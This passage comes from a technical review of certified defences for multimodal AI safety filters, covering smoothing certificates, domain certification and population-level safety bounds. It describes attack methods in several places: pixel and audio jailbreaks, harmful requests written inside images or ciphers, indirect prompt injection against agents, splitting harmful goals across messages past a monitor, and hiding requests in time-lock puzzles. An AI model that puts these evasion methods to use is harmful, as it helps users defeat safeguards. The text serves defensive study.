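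| Certificate | Image radius | Suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both together | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint certificate's two averages don't apply at the same time, so they may understate what is lost by certifying image and text together. The average radius of 3.76 is for one suffix token, while 3.07 is the average of the largest number of tokens certified. Both averages cover only 100 examples, chosen because at least one method could certify them. If the other 300 had no certificate, the average over all 400 would be about 0.8 tokens.

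Certified accuracy is a better measure of what the certificate covers. With σ = 0.5, it was 38% for an image radius of 0.5 and three suffix tokens. With five or more tokens, hardly any pair was certified, even for almost no change to the image. The formula for masks, which is also nearly exact for random tokens, explains why. To certify five tokens with β = 0.25, the filter must flag more than 99.9% of the noisy copies. Six tokens would require more than 99.97%, which 10,000 copies can't establish even if the filter flags all of them.

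With more text noise, certificates extend to more tokens, but fewer examples receive one. At σ = 1.0, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average certificate from 2.3 to 4.0 tokens, while the share of examples with a certificate fell from 82% to 59%. Delattre and colleagues write that certificates at this σ become vacuous beyond three tokens, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.0 unless the results come from different examples.

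If the attacker can change any token instead of adding a suffix, the average falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate. For some memes, no correct filter could be certified against even one changed token, because a single change can make the meme harmless. "Look how many people love you" is cruel on a picture of a lone tumbleweed, but Kiela and colleagues count the meme as harmless if "love" becomes "hate", so a filter should then stop flagging it.

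The method gave similar results on another benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, averaging 3.62 tokens for text and a radius of 3.37 for images. But just 126 of the benchmark's 1,680 examples (7.5%) were harmful only in combination. Xiao and colleagues class this benchmark as safe text with unsafe images, so it isn't surprising that few passed the selection.

### How much comes from the threshold?

Delattre and colleagues took their decision threshold of 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000, from Chen and colleagues. For an attack on the image alone, with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a majority vote gives a certified radius of 0.64. Using the lower threshold instead raises the radius to 2.60, so three quarters of the larger radius comes from lowering the threshold.

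For joint attacks, whether there is a certificate often depends on the threshold. The next table shows the certified image radius, calculated using the formula for masks with σ = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.999 on p_A. About 9,997 flags out of 10,000 would give that bound.

| Tokens changed | τ = 0.000046 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 2.71 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.20 | none |
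| 2 | 2.66 | 1.57 | none |
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.58 | none |
| 4 | 1.46 | none | none |
| 5 | none | none | none |

A majority vote can't certify even one changed token here, because β is below one half.

The average radii in the experiment probably come from σ = 1.0, although Delattre and colleagues don't state the value. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no image radius could exceed 3.61, but the averages are 3.76 and 3.99. At σ = 1.0, the low threshold adds 3.91 to the image-only radius, so an example with the average radius of 3.99 would have a radius of 0.08 under a majority vote. Even with the low threshold, 3.76 is less than a sixth of the L2 length that a limit of 16/255 allows on a 224 by 224 picture, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

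Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter directly on 20 examples, changing the suffix and the image in turn. Within the certified budgets, about 74% of the noisy copies were classified as safe. Their definition of this figure is ambiguous, but this reading fits their conclusion. The attack needed more than 99.995% to get past the low threshold, so it failed. It also failed with three times the image budget, and with four extra tokens, where the safe share reached 90%. But a majority-vote filter would, on average, have let the attacked pairs through.

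### What about harmless pairs?

A threshold this low is practical only if the filter almost never flags a noisy copy of a harmless pair. Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for harmless pairs, though they did check that Gaussian noise alone doesn't make the filter output "Unsafe", which rules out one cause of false alarms.

The calibration by Chen and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because they used harmless text prompts and different filters. If LLaVAGuard wrongly flagged one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless holiday photo and its caption, that rate would be twice the threshold, and the smoothed filter would have to label the pair unsafe. The benign confounders, which make up 40% of the Hateful Memes test set, would be a demanding test because each differs from a hateful meme only in its image or its text.

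The threshold also makes the filter slow. Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone, because the method tries several token budgets. Calculating F and V takes less than a second of this. A faster version, which handles up to eight tokens in one run, took 44 seconds, but its average image radius fell from 2.07 to 1.55 and its average token budget from 1.48 to 1.23. A deployed filter needs about 100,000 copies at this threshold, which would take 26 minutes for each pair a user sends at the speed of the image-only test.

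As with any certified filter, the guarantee covers the filter's verdict, not a multimodal model's answer when a pair gets through. The experiment used only examples that LLaVAGuard already flagged, so the results also don't measure how many harmful pairs it misses. In the pilot experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a model gave unsafe responses to almost half of the requests with harm in the image, which suggests that such misses could be common.

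### Voting on samples of each input

An earlier method, from 2024, also certifies changes to several inputs at once. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *MMCert*, keep a random sample of elements from each input, such as pixels or video frames, and discard the rest. The base model labels many such samples and the most common label wins. The attacker can change r₁ elements of the first input and r₂ of the second by any amount. If the inputs have n₁ and n₂ elements and the method keeps k₁ and k₂, the chance that a sample contains none of the changed elements is

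O = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] · [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack can affect at most a share 1 − O of the votes, so the result can't change if the winner leads by more than 2(1 − O).

Wang and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first was to recognise a speaker's emotion from video and audio, keeping 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each kind, O is about 0.61 and the winner needs a lead of 78 percentage points. More than 40% of the test clips had that lead. An older method that samples from both inputs as a single pool certified none. With ten changed frames of each kind, the required lead is 93 points, more than their 100 votes per clip could establish, so certified accuracy fell to zero. The second task was to find the road in a camera image paired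 with a depth image, using about 1% of the pixels.

A few frames can be enough to show that someone is angry, but a hateful meme may depend on a single word and one part of the picture. A sample that keeps half of each input contains both only a quarter of the time. Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of sampling with LLaVAGuard on about 100 of their memes. On average, the filter flagged 12% of the samples when half of the tokens and image patches were kept, and 5.6% when a fifth were kept. None of the memes received a certificate, even when the researchers kept all of one input and a fifth of the other.

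The comparison isn't quite fair to MMCert, because Delattre and colleagues must have used a much higher decision threshold for it, probably a majority vote. They report that no meme exceeded the threshold, but an average of 12% is more than two thousand times the lower threshold of 0.000046. The lower threshold wouldn't have helped a typical meme, though. If the method keeps half of the tokens, one changed token can affect half of the samples, so the filter has to flag more than 50% of them before the attack, or more than 20% if the method keeps a fifth. The averages were far below both figures.

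Training might matter more. Wang and colleagues trained their models on sampled inputs because ordinary models do badly on them. LLaVAGuard apparently had no such training, but the hybrid method used a denoiser to clean up its noisy images. The two methods also cover different attacks. MMCert allows any change to a limited number of pixels, whereas an L2 radius limits the total size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73, so a radius of 3.76 covers only four such pixels.

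## Which attacks on multimodal models do the certificates leave out?

The certificates leave out most of the attacks that people use against multimodal models. An ordinary pixel attack makes changes about ten times larger than the certificates cover. In many other attacks, the attacker writes the request inside a picture, rephrases it, speaks it aloud or plants it on a web page, and none of these methods depends on small changes.

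### Certified radii next to real attacks

An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows each value in a picture to change by up to 8 grey levels. If the picture has d values, the whole change can have an L2 length of up to (8/255)√d. Projected gradient descent tends to push many values to the limit, so this maximum length is a fair guide to the size of a real attack. The table compares this length with a certified radius of 1.60, the largest that can be proved with 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5.

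| Picture size | Values | L2 length at 8/255 | L2 length at 16/255 | Radius 1.60 spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 24.3 | 1.1 grey levels |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 18.3 | 36.5 | 0.7 grey levels |
| 672 × 672 | 1,354,752 | 36.5 | 73.0 | 0.35 grey levels |

In a 336-pixel picture, the certificate would allow an attacker to change about half of the values by a single grey level.

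Which row applies is uncertain, because neither Seferis and colleagues nor Delattre and colleagues state the resolution of their pictures or the scale of their pixel values. Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, which reads tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and can combine several tiles for a larger picture. If they added the noise after the usual preprocessing, which stretches the pixel scale, a radius of 1.60 would be only about 0.43 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

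The next table assumes 336×336-pixel images with pixel values from 0 to 1 for every system. The last column gives each radius as a share of 18.3, the L2 norm of an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255.

| What the certificate protects | Radius | Share of an 8/255 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct caption among the top five (Xia and colleagues, average) | 0.16 | 1% |
| At least 99% of answers harmless (10,000 unanimous votes) | 0.44 | 2% |
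| Image vector stays similar (Xia and colleagues, average) | 0.51 | 3% |
| Image class (Xia and colleagues, average) | 1.14 | 6% |
| Majority of answers harmless (10,000 unanimous votes) | 1.60 | 9% |
| Filter keeps flagging, with one added token (Delattre and colleagues, average) | 3.76 | 21% |

The figures from Xia and colleagues are for SigLIP 2, their best encoder. Captions do worst because many have similar meanings, so a small rotation of the image vector can change which one matches best. The filter does best largely because its decision threshold is very low.

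More noise would increase the radius, but to cover a full 8/255 attack with 10,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 5.7 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No current model could read a picture through that much noise.

Models are often more robust than their certificates show, but not by enough to protect them against larger attacks. Xia and colleagues attacked their smoothed CLIP encoder, whose average certified radius was 0.46. Their strongest attack failed on 98% of pictures at L2 length 2, on 58% at length 4 and on only 5% at length 8. Even the measured protection had therefore mostly gone by length 8, which is shorter than a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows on a 224-pixel picture.

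The certificates cover some of the smallest attacks by Carlini and colleagues, but an attacker who fails with a small change can try a larger one. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) varied the limit on the size of the change for two older open models. It found that attacks generally became more successful as the limit rose to 64/255, but were slightly less successful with no limit. An attacker who only optimises pixels therefore gains little from removing the limit, but removing it also lets an attacker put something meaningful in the picture.

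### Requests inside pictures

Suppose an attacker writes a short sentence in black on a white picture. If the letters cover 2,000 pixels, the change has an L2 length of about 77. Even a certified radius that large would help little, because if the model obeys the written request, the certificate may only confirm that it would also obey a slightly noisier version.

Azulay and colleagues measured how models respond to requests hidden in visual puzzles, with five attempts for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, refused 95% of requests in a text cipher and fully complied with 4%. It refused only 46% of requests in a visual cipher and complied with 13.5%. It complied with fewer requests in visual riddles (5%) than in written ones (22%), mainly because it misunderstood 68% of the visual riddles. A model that solved them better might be easier to attack. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model,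 complied with about 60% of the cipher requests in either form.

A model's safety on text is weak evidence of its safety on pictures. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that the odds of a successful jailbreak were 1.2 times as high for GPT-5 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with text alone, and 1.7 times as high with multimodal prompts.

More recent models are also vulnerable. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of multimodal attacks, tested each strategy with a fixed set of 1,100 attacks. One set succeeded 49% of the time against GPT-5.5, and two sets succeeded 38% and 53% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated judge scored the responses, so these rates carry the usual uncertainty about what counts as harmful.

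### The same request in other words

Rewording a request usually changes far more than the two or three tokens that text certificates cover, and translating it changes nearly every token in it. Delattre and colleagues note that many existing defences remain vulnerable when attackers switch languages.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested how defences with formal guarantees perform when an attack falls outside the theorem's assumptions. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were fluent stories, role-plays or hypothetical scenarios, with no odd-looking suffix.

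Without a defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. The rate was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The rates varied widely between models. Four of the six refused every prompt when undefended, while Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate to 38%.

The erase-and-check guarantee didn't help against role-play prompts because the harm is spread through the whole text, so erasing the end doesn't leave a plain harmful request. Pratap and colleagues erased up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, and the success rate didn't change. In all 1,800 runs, the filter classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way, so the erasures provided no new information.

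DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 prompts without a defence but complied with 11% under erase-and-check. Erase-and-check only rejects prompts, so it can't make the model more compliant, and the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as random sampling. This weakens comparisons between individual models, but the uniform verdicts don't depend on those comparisons.

The best-defended commercial models resist rewording much better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. The strongest attack, which searches through many rewordings and builds on the ones that get furthest, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording succeeded in 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% of attempts, respectively. These rates are per attempt, and an attacker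 can make many.

### Sound and video

No certificate for audio or video jailbreaks appears to have been published yet. The closest result is MMCert's certificate for an emotion classifier, a model that doesn't generate answers.

Qi and colleagues predicted in 2023 that attacks like theirs would also work through audio. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested several such attacks on ten open models. Plainly spoken harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time. When the attacker tried many acoustic versions of the same request and kept the best, the rate rose to 46%. One of the two defences tested lowered this rate only to 44%. Both defences also made the models refuse more harmless requests, with the refusal rate rising from 17% to 31% under one and to 46% under the other.

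A developer could in principle smooth a recording in the same way as an image, but the certificate would cover only very small changes. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 samples, so a radius of 1.60 allows an average change per sample of about 0.4% of the maximum volume. Saying the same sentence in a different voice, or slightly faster, changes almost every sample by more than that.

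Video has the same problem on a larger scale. If a model reads 16 frames of 336 by 336 pixels, an 8/255 attack can have an L2 length of 73, four times the figure for one frame. Neighbouring frames are similar, so a model might tolerate more noise in a video than in a single frame, but the noise would have to be four times as strong just to offset the increase in attack length.

The evidence for published audio defences comes from testing. *AudioJailbreak* (May 2025) reported that no defence designed for audio jailbreaks was known. Its own attack still succeeded more than 20% of the time after compression and other processing meant to disrupt it. *AEGIS* (2026) has since introduced a defence that uses a model's internal signals. Its evaluation measures how often six audio models gave unsafe answers under known attacks, but provides no bound for unknown ones.

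Research on attacks is also thinner for audio and video than for images. Jain and colleagues compared 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models. Of these, 58 covered images or video, 9 covered audio and 4 covered video specifically.

### Instructions planted for an agent

An AI agent is a model that can act as well as answer, for example by opening web pages or sending email. To do this, it reads a lot of material that its user didn't write. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or picture, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user.

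Small changes could matter here because the attacker is a third party. If someone slightly alters a trusted picture, a certificate could guarantee that the agent's next action stays the same. But an attacker who controls the page has no reason to keep the change small. Delattre and colleagues present their suffix certificate as protection against prompt injection, but it covers suffixes of only about three tokens on average, and most planted instructions are longer.

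*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Anthropic, 2025) reports how often planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent. They succeeded in 23.6% of tests without special safeguards and in 11.2% with new safeguards. These figures are for a 2025 system, so they don't show how well current agents resist such attacks.

Some researchers try to limit what an agent can do with untrusted material, instead of proving that the agent will ignore instructions in it. Delattre and colleagues mention one approach that controls the capabilities each piece of data gives the agent. If a web page can never cause the agent to send an email, it doesn't matter how the attacker words the instruction. Such a rule can protect against harmful actions, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing a harmful answer.

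### Is small-distance robustness the wrong target?

The objection that researchers should study other attacks is older than multimodal chatbots. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at the security problems that researchers had used to justify work on tiny perturbations, and argued that real attackers in those situations rarely need to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

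The argument applies even more clearly to users who jailbreak a model themselves, since they have nobody to hide the change from.

Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their threat models can't capture every attack, and cite a 2024 talk by Nicholas Carlini when they mention "persistent concerns" about how much adversarial robustness matters in practice. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, describes small-perturbation robustness as a toy problem on which a decade of research had made slow progress. It argues that the problems posed by language models are worse, because they are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

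That last point can also support work on certificates, because a small-distance guarantee is at least clear enough for someone to check whether a defence provides it. Developers want something closer to "no user can get harmful help by any means", but nobody knows how to state that precisely enough to prove it.

A proof permanently rules out the attacks it covers, and the *Jailbreak Connectivity* experiments show that bounded pixel attacks still work on recent models. But the proofs cover only the weakest of these attacks, and an attacker who isn't trying to hide can choose a stronger one. Permanence is therefore a weak argument at present for using certificates against jailbreaks by users.

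The second reply is that certificates lead to more honest testing, and the audit by Pratap and colleagues supports it. Theorems have to state their assumptions, so Pratap and colleagues could write down, before looking at the results, how each defence would fail if its assumption were false. For defences without a theorem, they first had to work out what the designers had implicitly assumed. Even a certificate that covers few real attacks can show exactly where a defence stops being reliable.

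### Can any filter be complete?

A larger radius would not solve every problem, because filters have theoretical limits on what they can recognise. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives several arguments about filters that judge the meaning of a model's input or output.

Language models can write programs, and no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, a result from the theory of computation. No filter can therefore correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. A filter could still block every harmful program by rejecting any it can't show to be safe, but it would also reject many harmless ones.

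Another argument is that a user can instruct the model to encode its answer, so that it passes the filter as a meaningless string, and then decode it. This assumes that the model can apply the code and that the system allows unreadable output. A developer could ban such output, but a clever code might produce text that looks ordinary.

The argument about splitting a task is harder to rebut. A user can divide a harmful project into harmless questions, then combine the answers. Malicious software, for example, may combine functions that are all common in legitimate programs. The argument assumes that each part is permissible and that the user can assemble them. A filter that judged each part correctly would let them all through, and a certificate for each verdict would be valid.

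Pratap and colleagues tested a version of this by spreading harmful goals over four messages. The attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations on average, and they worked at least some of the time on all six models, including the four that had refused every single-message jailbreak. A monitor read the whole conversation after each message but flagged only 12% of the successful attacks. Pratap and colleagues had to design its stopping rule themselves, so a better monitor might catch more. A monitor could connect questions that an attacker sends from separate accounts or to different models only if it could see all of them.

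In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues conclude that robustness alone can't make a model safe. They propose measuring how much forbidden knowledge an attacker can infer from a model's combined answers. They also prove that limiting this leakage makes the model less useful, because the same facts serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

Developers usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can let attacks past the filter. Their proof uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation that can't be sped up by working in parallel.

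Roughly, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't, and under the cryptographic assumptions it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the model's output is computationally intractable.

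The theorem shows that there are models for which no efficient prompt filter works. It doesn't show that this is true of every model, or that today's chatbots would reliably solve such puzzles. The theorem also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from external filters and has to involve the model's own judgement. Their result is most relevant to designs like erase-and-check with DistilBERT, where a small filter protects a much larger model.

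None of this contradicts the certificates, because the attacks in these theorems use inputs that the filter never flags in the first place.

### What the laboratories rely on

Laboratories have described several layers of protection, all supported by tests instead of proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes one defence against requests written inside pictures. The system extracts any text from the image and passes it to the same kind of moderation tool that checks typed prompts. This addresses an attack that pixel certificates leave out, but it works only if the system can extract the text, so it is less suited to visual riddles and ciphers.

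Anthropic has relied on trained classifiers that check what users send and what the model writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%. By comparison, a smoothing certificate with 10,000 votes multiplies the computation needed for an answer by 10,000.

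Neither document offers a robustness certificate as evidence, nor does Anthropic's account of its browser agent. They date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show what the laboratories' newest systems use. The systems that Seferis, Xia, Delattre and their colleagues certified were all research experiments on openly available models.

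## Can safety be guaranteed over outputs or over a population of prompts instead?

Two other kinds of guarantee don't require the attacker to keep changes small. An output bound limits how likely a model is to give a particular answer to any input, including one chosen by an attacker. However, the published method only keeps a model on its subject and doesn't detect harmful answers within that subject. A population bound limits how often a model fails on prompts drawn at random from a stated source. It can measure harm directly, but it stops holding once an attacker chooses the prompts.

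### A guide that never sees the prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) develops an output bound for chatbots with a narrow job. Its example is a health service's chatbot that a user tries to trick into helping with tax fraud. A large general language model L takes the prompt x and generates an answer y. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject, then computes how probable y is as text of that kind. G does not receive the prompt, so an attacker can influence it only through the answer.

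The method, VALID, has four steps:

1. Sample an answer y from L.
2. Compute L(y | x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the guide's probability for the same text.
3. Return the answer if log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a limit that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise try again, up to T times in total, and then decline to answer.

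If M is the whole system, the theorem is

for all x, M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof has two cases. For any given prompt, if y fails the test in step 3, the user never sees it. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and L has at most T chances to propose y. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so no prompt can raise the bound.

Suppose k = 5 and T = 1, so that 2^k is 32. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 1/1,000, the bound is (32/1,000)^20, or about 10^−30. If it gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1/10, the bound is far above 1 and doesn't restrict the answer. The bound restricts an answer only when the probability per token is below 1/32, and it then shrinks as the answer gets longer.

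A jailbreak normally tries to make L as likely as possible to give the forbidden answer, but here that pushes the ratio over the limit and the system rejects the answer. Emde and colleagues point out that an off-topic answer can get through only if the prompt makes L unlikely to give it.

### The cost in good answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Training the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers took about two hours on eight H100 processors. The off-topic answers came from SQuAD, a general question-answering set, with its medical categories removed. When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of good answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had a bound below 10^−10 on all three subjects.

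A developer would more likely choose the bound first and then measure how much usefulness is lost. To keep the bound below 10^−5 for every off-topic answer in the medical test, the system had to reject 15% of good answers. The score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At 10^−10 it fell to 47.7%. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the wrong rejections at most settings of k and made the bound only five times larger.

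These bounds apply to one exact answer at a time, which is a serious weakness. A user who wants tax-fraud advice doesn't care how the chatbot words it. To bound the chance of any forbidden answer, we have to add up the bounds for all of them. For the set F of forbidden answers with N tokens, this gives

Pr[answer is in F | x] ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F),

where G(F) is the total probability that the guide gives to the whole set. With k = 5 and N = 20, the multiplier is about 10^30. The guide would have to give all forbidden 20-token answers together a probability below 10^−30, or the bound would be vacuous.

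Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this sum in practice, so they report the largest bound among the answers in a finite test set. Their figure of 10^−5 means that no single answer in that set has more than a one in 100,000 chance of appearing. They also suggest that a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year could aim for about 10^−9. That calculation is correct for one particular answer, but the yearly total for all off-topic answers could be much higher.

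### On the subject and still harmful

The guide measures whether an answer resembles text about the permitted subject, not whether the answer is harmless. A medical guide would probably give similar probabilities to a sentence recommending a safe dose and one recommending a fatal dose. Emde and colleagues make the same general point, writing that VALID is likely incapable of "*aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it". The guide also doesn't measure whether an answer fits the question. For example, "Once a year" is a reasonable answer when someone asks how often to file tax reports, but not when they ask how often to shower.

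Keeping a medical chatbot on its subject would still prevent many harms, such as help with fraud or malicious software. The method works much less well for general assistants, because their everyday conversations cover chemistry, medicine and computer security. A guide trained on all of these subjects would assign fairly high probability to many dangerous answers.

Emde and colleagues tested only text prompts, but their proof does not require x to be text. If x is an image together with a question, L(y | x) is still a probability and the guide still takes only the answer as input. The bound should therefore hold for every image, including one with a harmful request written across it, a case no distance-based certificate covers. This is an inference from the theorem, and no one seems to have published a test of it.

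With images, the system would probably reject more good answers unless the developer raised k. Answers about a picture often contain details that can't be predicted without seeing it, such as the total on a receipt. L would give these tokens a high probability and the guide would give them a low one. Showing the guide the image would solve this problem, but an attacker could then use the image to manipulate the guide.

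### A fixed list of actions

If L always picks the most likely token, its answer has probability 1 and VALID's test depends only on the guide. The guide then implicitly defines a fixed set of permitted answers. For a system with few tasks, a developer can instead list the permitted answers by hand and have ordinary software block everything else.

Suppose a customer service agent can look up an order, refund up to $50 or pass the customer to a person. If the software works correctly and the agent has no other way to act, the chance of any other action is zero, whatever image or text the agent receives. This guarantee doesn't require sampling or a judge, and it doesn't depend on the model's size.

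However, the list doesn't ensure that the model picks the right action. In driving tests in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the open model LLaVA-1.5 was shown a barrier in front of the car and answered that the car didn't need to stop because the road was clear. Any list of driving commands has to include both stopping and driving on, so a list alone can't prevent this mistake. A stricter rule could allow the car to drive on only when a separate distance sensor finds no obstacle. That rule would hold even if an attacker controlled the camera image, as long as they couldn't also fool the sensor.

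Permitted actions can also add up to something harmful, for example if an attacker persuades the agent to issue a hundred refunds. The developer can limit the number of refunds, but only by anticipating the problem. And if the permitted actions include "write a reply to the customer", the reply can contain any text.

### The rule of three

A population bound starts with a source of prompts, such as a random sample of last month's user requests. A tester draws n prompts independently, collects the answers and counts the harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

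p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is called the rule of three, and it approximates the Clopper-Pearson bound when there are no failures. After 50 harmless answers in a row, the upper bound on the harmful rate is 5.8%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million harmless answers, or 69 days of computing at two seconds each. At that rate, a service that answered a billion prompts a day could still produce a thousand harmful answers daily.

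A single harmful answer among the three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. Higher confidence also requires more trials for the same bound, because the bound with no harmful answers rises to about 7/n at 99.9% confidence.

The same rule applies when a tester samples many answers to one prompt. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) saw no harmful answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound from the lower setting would not apply to a product that uses the higher one.

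When harmful answers are rare, ordinary sampling usually finds none, so it can't give a lower bound above zero on their probability. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search the tree of possible answers, steering towards harmful ones, and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The true probability can't be below this sum, even if the search misses many harmful answers. This method can prove that a model is unsafe, but a low sum doesn't show that it is safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a different distribution and reweights the results to match the original model. Its experiments cover single questions and models that don't reason before answering.

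### Bias and dangerous conversations

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied population bounds to social bias. They gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as a man or a woman in the same profession, and put the same randomly drawn prefix in front of both. The prefixes were random tokens, mixtures of instructions from known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. A bias detector then compared the two answers.

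Each certificate used 50 random prefixes and gave a 95% confidence interval for the chance of an unbiased answer. On 250 prompt pairs about professions, GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% with the main jailbreak unchanged. With mixed jailbreaks, the average interval was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B, whose answers were unbiased 100% of the time without a prefix. These models are old, but the comparison shows that random variations can reveal a weakness that a fixed test set misses.

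Many of the other intervals ran from 93% to 100%, the best result that 50 samples can give with this method. A two-sided interval splits the 5% error between its lower and upper limits, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 3.7/n, so even 50 successes out of 50 can't rule out a 7% failure rate. The detector also matched human judgments in only 76% of cases, so the intervals are a better guide to the detector's labels than to bias itself.

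A guarantee about conversations needs a population of whole conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) took 68 dangerous goals (28 chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime) and produced 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They linked questions with similar meanings and generated conversations by moving between questions at random. Because they judged whole conversations, they didn't have to multiply together the bounds for separate turns, as Liu and colleagues did.

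The table shows their median 95% intervals for the share of cybercrime conversations that produced a catastrophic answer. Each interval comes from 50 conversations judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Linked questions | Linked questions ending near the goal | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
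| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful answers depended heavily on how the questions were chosen, and jailbreak prefixes affected DeepSeek-R1 the most. Each interval applies to only one way of generating conversations, so no single number describes a model's risk. Nova Premier did best, largely because its built-in filters often blocked unsafe content, but even its best intervals don't rule out a harmful answer in one conversation out of 14.

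### Bounds for models that see

*Lumos* extends population bounds to images, using a programming language for describing populations of test cases that a simulator can turn into pictures. For the driving tests, Chaudhary and colleagues generated random road scenes and asked two open vision-language models simple questions about them. Because the program placed the objects, the researchers had the right answers and could check replies by matching text, without a judge. Each 95% interval for the share of correct answers comes from 200 scenes.

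| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the car need to stop? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Can the car turn right? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Can the car turn right? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |

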